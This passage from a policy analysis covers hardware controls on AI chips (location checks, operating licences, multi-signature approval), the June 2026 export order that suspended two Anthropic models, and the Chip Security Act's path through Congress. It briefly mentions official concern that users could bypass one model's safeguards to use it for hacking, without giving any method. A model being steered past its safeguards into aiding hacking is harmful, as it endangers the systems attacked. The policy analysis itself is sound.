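All these objections concern controls that the United States would impose on others, so they do not show that China would refuse checks that applied equally to both countries. Petrie and colleagues quote a statement that Chinese and Western scientists issued in Beijing in March 2024, which called for international coordination, as in the Cold War, to prevent an AI catastrophe. The quoted passage does not mention chip features. China would therefore probably reject a check run by the United States, but it is much harder to predict how it would respond to one run by both governments.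 If the United States had first used the hardware to catch Chinese buyers, though, Chinese negotiators would have an obvious reason to distrust it.

### The Anthropic order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two AI models from the American company Anthropic, without using any chip feature. It sent Anthropic a private letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Mythos 5 was available only to selected organisations, mainly for cyber defence, while Fable 5 had more safeguards and was for general use. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

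The government was worried that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it for hacking. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter did not explain the concern in detail. The company had seen a demonstration of one narrow method, which found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

The department relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it allowed certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, and Fable 5 was back worldwide by 1 July. Anthropic said it would give federal authorities early access to test its future models (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

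The Commerce Department had stretched its usual powers to issue the order, citing its authority over emerging technologies and over exports that might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says there was no precedent for using those grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

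Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications. Kessler also said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the government's process for early access to new models. That process is officially voluntary. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

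The order was a national control in its design, because one government made the decision and the rule depended on a user's nationality rather than what the user did. Its terms would have allowed an American criminal to keep using Fable 5, but not a French team defending a power grid.

Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, makes much the same criticism but thinks the likely aim was safety. In *The Anthropic episode*, he bases this on press reports that officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, Americans included. They apparently had no law that would let them quickly order this, so they used export controls, which apply to foreigners.

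Some people suspected that the government was targeting Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* mentions speculation about an earlier dispute, in which the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Bove says the Pentagon did this after Anthropic refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The reported request to withdraw the models from everyone is good evidence that Washington was not trying to put foreigners at a disadvantage, but it doesn't rule out a grudge against Anthropic. Outsiders could not properly test either explanation because the government did not publish its letter or its evidence.

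If the Commerce Department controlled operating licences, it might be able to treat chips the same way. It could privately write to the issuer and tell it to stop renewing a company's licences, and customers might not learn the reason until much later, if at all.

### European fears of an American off-switch

French politicians from Jordan Bardella on the far right to Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the left treated the withdrawal as proof that France depends too much on American technology. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the University of Oxford, told Fortune (2026) that Europeans had always known about this dependence but had never felt what it was like to "face the kill switch". The European Commission had already proposed measures to strengthen Europe's own cloud, AI and chip industries on 3 June, nine days before the order.

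The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) links the order to American controls on Nvidia chips and treats both as attempts to contain rivals. It also gives two earlier examples of American services being cut off. Adobe suspended its software in Venezuela in 2019 after a US executive order, and a French judge at the International Criminal Court lost access to American digital services under US sanctions.

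The council adds that hosting a service in France would not stop an American company from switching it off. A French company that owns its chips and runs a downloaded model on them is better protected, because the US government could refuse to let it buy more chips but could not disable the ones it already has. An operating licence that relied on keys held in the US would remove that protection. This is probably the best European argument against such licences, but it does not apply to a location check that can't disable a chip.

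Christakis thinks it is wrong to call the June order a kill switch aimed at Europe, because Americans lost the models too. That is a fair correction, but it would not much reassure a European buyer, whose business would stop whether Washington meant to harm Europe or was worried about hackers.

### How a government could misuse the power

A government that could stop chips from working might use this power against a foreign rival, a company it disliked or its critics at home. In a trade dispute, for example, it could refuse to renew the licences of every chip in another country. It could also refuse renewals to one AI developer but not its competitors. Gomes cites a 2024 warning from the researcher Jai Vipra that governments could shut down computing they found inconvenient, and that surveillance tools tend to be put to new uses.

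Dissidents would be harder to target directly, because most proposals cover data-centre chips, not phones or laptops. But a government could threaten to disable a cloud company's chips unless the company dropped an opposition newspaper as a customer.

Petrie and colleagues reply that a determined government could do much of this without new hardware. It could let only licensed cloud companies buy powerful chips, then make those companies monitor and control their customers. This reply is strong for companies within a government's own territory, as the Anthropic order showed, but weaker for chips abroad, where an operating licence would give the issuing government a new power over foreign property.

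A system shared by several governments could also give one of them an advantage. *International Security Applications* describes a scenario in which a state secretly learns how to disable the rules on a very large number of chips. If changing the rules required that state's signature, it could refuse to sign and keep everyone else bound by limits it had escaped.

### Proposed limits and their gaps

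Gomes wants several parties to approve any decision to stop or slow chips, much as more than one authorised person must agree before anyone can use a nuclear weapon. The effect depends on how many signatures a chip needs. If it needs k signatures from n governments to keep running, n − k + 1 governments can stop it by refusing to sign. With seven governments:

| Signatures needed to renew a licence | Governments that must refuse to stop a chip |
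|---|---|
| 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 7 | 1 |

*International Security Applications* suggests that a signature from any one of a group of major states could be enough to license a chip. If France were in the group, Washington could not stop a French company's chips without French agreement. But China could also keep licensing a Chinese developer that was breaking a treaty. Requiring more signatures makes it easier to stop violations, but also easier for a few governments to abuse the system. A group of allies could still act together against a rival. Joint control of licensing also would not prevent a government from ordering its own companies to stop a service, as Washington did in June.

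Open designs would let rivals look for hidden backdoors, but rivals could still miss a subtle weakness. *International Security Applications* notes long-standing suspicions that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards that outsiders could study. Publishing a design also does not prove that the factory followed it.

The paper proposes putting two security processors beside each chip, one from each rival bloc, and locking the chip if their outputs differ. In its example, this raises the cost of security from 5 percent to 10 percent of the chip's price, or from $1,250 to $2,500 for a $25,000 chip. Neither bloc alone could then secretly allow forbidden work. But a bloc that could make its processor give a wrong answer on command could lock the other's chips.

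Chips with narrower functions would be harder to misuse. For example, a chip that could prove facts about its computations but not block them would give a government no new way to stop the chip. The owner could also withhold the proof, although a government could punish that. According to *International Security Applications*, agreements based only on such proofs would probably be more stable than rules the chips enforce, because if one side cheated, the other could respond immediately without first unlocking its own chips. However, such a chip could not stop a forbidden training run.

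A location lock is another fairly narrow control. The chip would run only near an approved server. Whoever controlled the servers could choose where the chips were allowed to run, but could not single out one company's chips in a shared building. They could still disable all the locked chips in a city or country by turning off the servers there.

Gomes would add public records of every decision, rules that expire unless governments renew them, and formal seats for civil society groups on the oversight body. These measures would make long-running abuse harder to hide but would do less against a short shutdown. The Anthropic order lasted 19 days, so a yearly review would probably have come months after customers got the models back.

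Chips could also permanently allow any model that the authorities had once approved. That would protect customers from a sudden change of policy, but nobody could withdraw the approval if the model later proved dangerous. If Fable 5 had been protected this way and its safeguards had been as weak as officials feared, the chips would have kept running it.

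## Can such a mandate become law?

A rule on the location of exported chips could become law before the end of 2026. Congressional leaders plan to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. But the version that a House committee approved in March 2026 would let the Commerce Department accept on-site audits instead of location checks, so the law might not require anything new in the chips. Proposals to require operating licences, or to check what chips compute, have made much less progress.

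### What the Chip Security Act would require

The bill covers advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. As introduced, it identified them mainly by entries 3A090 and 4A090 on the US control list. In the March 2026 text, which Rehman quotes, the requirement applies when anyone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. Chips sent to Germany or Malaysia would both need the safeguard, while chips that stay in the United States would be exempt.

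Commerce would have up to a year after the law passed to require a "chip security mechanism". The mechanism would have to show reliably whether someone had illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern. It could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical safeguard. Accepted methods would include periodic audits at the buyer's site, certification by the company and ping-based checks. Commerce would decide which to require and could choose just one.

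The text limits this duty in two ways. The mechanism only has to work "to the maximum extent practicable", and it has to use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the law is enacted. The second limit would make it hard for Commerce to demand tamper-proof hardware, which is still years away. It would be a weak excuse for avoiding ping-based checks, because Nvidia already has software that does them.

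The bill only orders a study of stronger features, which in the Senate version could cover ways to slow or disable smuggled chips. The clause against kill switches also bars reading the bill as requiring geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. Commerce would therefore need other legal authority to require kill switches or geofencing.

BIS can already require location checks without a new law, by making them a condition of export licences. The bill would require BIS to do so, and a later administration could not drop the requirement without going back to Congress.

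### What the sponsors gave up

The May 2025 version gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification on exported chips. By March 2026 the deadline had doubled, and Commerce could choose methods that need no change to the chip. Rehman assumes that pressure from the Semiconductor Industry Association lengthened the deadline, but has no direct evidence.

Six extra months could matter. Prosecutors say the Supermicro smugglers moved about $510 million worth of servers to China between late April and mid-May 2025. At that pace, a network would move several billion dollars' worth in six months. The year is an upper limit, though, so Commerce could act sooner.

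Accepting audits was the bigger concession. The July 2025 draft already allowed them for air-gapped data centres, where they make sense, but the March text would let Commerce rely on them everywhere.

If exported chips ended up at 1,000 sites and Commerce wanted to visit each one four times a year, the ten new employees in the Congressional Budget Office's estimate would each have to make 400 visits a year, more than one every working day. Commerce would have to hire private auditors, visit less often or let more companies certify themselves. An audit-only scheme run on that budget would probably catch few smugglers other than careless ones.

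Much therefore depends on the Commerce Department, which many lawmakers don't trust to be strict. A growing number have criticised Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over the administration's refusal to add dozens of Chinese companies to a trade blacklist, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee authorised a subpoena in case Lutnick failed to appear before it on 17 December. He had promised to attend, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*.

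The concessions probably helped the bill pass the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42 to 0. Members who doubted the technology could vote for audits, while those who wanted pings could hope that Commerce would choose them. The vote is therefore good evidence that both parties want to do something about smuggling, but much weaker evidence that they want new features in chips.

### The defence bill

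The National Defense Authorization Act authorises military spending each year. Because it is so likely to pass, lawmakers attach other measures that might never get a vote of their own. The House and Senate write separate versions, negotiators agree on a single text, and both chambers vote on it.

In July 2026 a Senate amendment included the Chip Security Act and two other export control bills, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. Beijing denounced the move, as Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

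Chipmakers still had time to change the result. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September the two companies were lobbying the Trump administration to remove or soften the chip provisions. Lobbying had worked in 2025, when Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, taken out of that year's defence bill. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who sponsored the act, told Jensen Huang in December 2026 that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it.

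On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip bills for the first time. Politico called this "a significant endorsement", as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports, drawing on Bloomberg, that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills and that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed.

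On 4 December, Congress was still expected to release the final text within days. Negotiators can change a great deal at that stage, and they had already softened the MATCH Act. Faisal mentions both "location tracking" and "inventory monitoring" as possible requirements of the Chip Security Act, but only location tracking would be a chip feature, since inventory monitoring is a stock count.

President Trump had not publicly backed the bills. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said in Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill, because he wants more military spending and money for the war in Iran. That is a little too confident, since Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020 over unrelated provisions. But Congress overrode that veto and could do so again. The greater danger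 for the chip bills is that the White House gets Congress to weaken them before the vote.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, estimated a chance of up to 65 percent that at least a couple of the measures would pass. He expected the White House and Congress to trade concessions. His estimate covers the measures as a group rather than the Chip Security Act alone, but that bill would cost the industry less than the other two and looks like the easiest for the White House to accept.

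### What the Nvidia scandal changed

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require export-controlled AI chips to have location verification within 180 days of enactment. Exporters would have to report credible information that their chips had been diverted or tampered with. The bill would also direct the Commerce Department to study whether further security mechanisms should be required. To become law, it must pass both chambers of Congress and be signed by the president, or survive a veto.

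Lawmakers and advocates quickly said the news made new chip laws more likely, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026). On 12 November, House Speaker Mike Johnson described a "developing consensus" in Congress on limiting China's access to the technology.

But the House committee voted unanimously eight months before the scandal, and the Senate amendment came four months before it. The scandal seems to have mattered mainly because it weakened the opposition. Huang had said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion, but at the hearing on 3 December he told Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). After that, Nvidia could hardly argue that there was no smuggling for Congress to address.

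Nvidia also changed its public position. On 30 November it said it trusted Congress to limit which chips companies can export and how many, and it supported a law to back the new BIS rule on remote access. It also offered its own measures against smuggling, including the location tool for neoclouds abroad and continued checks at customers' sites. Huang told senators that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's job is to comply.

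The White House remained friendly to the company. Huang said that Trump had called him twice during his short absence, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure Nvidia's board about his return. So Nvidia may have lost much of its influence in Congress but kept a good deal of it with the president.

### Supporters and opponents

| Group | Position | Main reason given |
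|---|---|---|
| China hawks, such as Senators Cotton, Banks and Scott | For | Advanced chips could help China's military and AI companies |
| Democrats, such as Senator Warren and Representative Foster | For | Officials should be able to tell which country an exported chip is in |
| The Center for AI Safety's campaign arm | For | Location checks would reduce smuggling without broad export restrictions |
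| Semiconductor Industry Association | Against | The mechanisms are untested and may not be feasible |
| Nvidia | Lobbied against the package; now says it will comply with whatever the government decides | Built-in controls could create security weaknesses |
| White House | No public support for the bills | None given; Trump has allowed some chip sales to China |
| Chinese government | Against | The bills threaten global supply chains |

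Companies that sell tracking technology have a commercial interest in the bill, because exporters may have to buy products that are now optional. Their technical claims may still be right, but Commerce has good reason to have someone else test their products.

The White House has the most complicated position. Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s to China for a 25 percent fee, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). A president who negotiates over access to chips has reason to resist a law that fixes the terms. A location rule leaves him more room to negotiate than a ban does, because it does not decide who may buy.

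### Foster's account

Nvidia seems to view the technology more favourably in private than its trade group does in public. In November 2026 Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review that, in technical discussions, Nvidia representatives had said of the bill's tracking measures, "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America, which relays the interview, they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm Foster's description.

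Foster supports the bill, so he is not neutral, but his account is believable because Nvidia has since announced that it will require its own location tool for many foreign customers. His account doesn't prove that the Semiconductor Industry Association was dishonest, because the association speaks for many companies, and some may find the checks harder to add than Nvidia does. "We can do this" may also mean only that the chips can answer a ping, not that the check would withstand an attack by a smuggler.

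The statement matters legally as well as politically, because the March text requires Commerce to use techniques that are feasible when the law is enacted. If the largest chipmaker can already do ping-based checks, an official who chose audits alone would have trouble justifying that choice on technical grounds.

### The rest of the package

The Chip Security Act would arrive alongside much tougher measures. Reuters counted four chip export bills lawmakers were promoting in November, but the package Scott endorsed included only three.

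| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require tracking or other checks on exported AI chips |
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment for China; give partner countries 150 days to adopt matching controls |
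| Remote Access Security Act | Let Commerce stop Chinese companies from renting chips in foreign data centres |

Faisal reports that the AI Overwatch Act also has language on remote access, backed by Senator Dave McCormick, so part of the fourth bill's purpose may be achieved even if that bill does not pass.

Nvidia already can't sell Blackwell chips to China. The AI Overwatch Act would write that limit into law, so the president could not lift it as he lifted the limit on the H200. If the package became law at the end of December 2026, the ban would last until at least the middle of 2028, but Commerce could wait until December 2027 to require the location checks. Smugglers would have a protected market for 18 months, and for the first 12 there might be no new check on where the chips went.

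The package also reverses the bargain CNAS had in mind, in which chipmakers would add the features in return for easier exports. Congress is close to requiring the features and tightening exports at the same time. This helps explain why chipmakers lobbied against the provisions, even though the location check itself would cost them little. BIS could still use the checks to approve more sales to places like Malaysia, but the package's main terms don't commit it to doing so.

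### Why Congress can agree on location

The Senate hearing on 3 December showed how two people with opposite views of AI can support the same bill. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Scott says of the global race to develop AI that "losing this race is not an option". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, says that Congress needs "to rein in unlimited development" of AI. They would probably disagree about any rule that slowed American developers. But a location check helps both Scott, who wants to keep chips away from a rival, and Warren, who wants to keep them away from the Chinese military.

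It also requires nothing of the companies with the most influence in the United States. OpenAI, Google and the American cloud companies could go on using chips there as before. An operating licence on every AI chip, by contrast, would let a government agency halt their work, so they would have strong reason to lobby against it.

To require a check on workloads, Congress would also first have to decide which workloads to forbid or report. It has not passed a law that does this, and the reporting rule in President Biden's executive order did not outlast his presidency. A location check only requires lawmakers to agree that the chips should not be in China, and most already do.

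Commerce already has an agency, a control list and export penalties to build on. A national licensing system for chips would need an issuer that companies trusted to renew licences on time, and someone would have to cover the companies' losses if renewals were late.

All this makes the Chip Security Act a poor test of support for stronger controls. Some members who voted for it would oppose a rule that applied in Texas, and the bill they voted for included a clause against kill switches. The law could still make later steps easier, because chipmakers would get more practice protecting keys and the required study would give Congress cost estimates it doesn't have now.

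### What other countries would have to do

For now, the United States could impose much of such a mandate on its own. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and US export rules cover many foreign-made products that depend on American technology, including Nvidia chips shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan.

The mandate would leave a gap for chips designed in other countries. If a South Korean or European company produced a good alternative to Nvidia's chips, a buyer who disliked the checks could switch to it, unless that company's government imposed the same requirement. Under an international agreement, each country would therefore need to put a similar rule in its own export law. The governments would also have to accept one another's audits and tell each other when chips disappeared, since a smuggler can buy in one country and resell from another.

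Taiwan could do more than any other partner. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, including many that foreign companies design, so Taiwan could refuse to export AI chips that lacked the agreed mechanism. The rule would then affect designers even if their own governments hadn't adopted it. It would also put TSMC in the awkward position of enforcing rules against its own customers, and Taiwan would probably want assurance that other manufacturing countries would impose the same restriction.

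The Netherlands and Japan matter more for chipmaking machines. The MATCH Act would restrict equipment from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. If those machines helped China make more of its own chips, an American location rule would cover less of the world's computing power.

The MATCH Act also shows how hard it can be to get allies to agree. ASML expects to earn about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue in China. During negotiations, lawmakers replaced a ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement to get American permission. Allies would give up much less under a location rule, because their chipmakers could keep their legitimate customers. Allied governments would find it harder to settle who runs the servers and keeps the records. They are more likely to join if they can run the checks on their own companies' chips than if every reply has to go to Washington.
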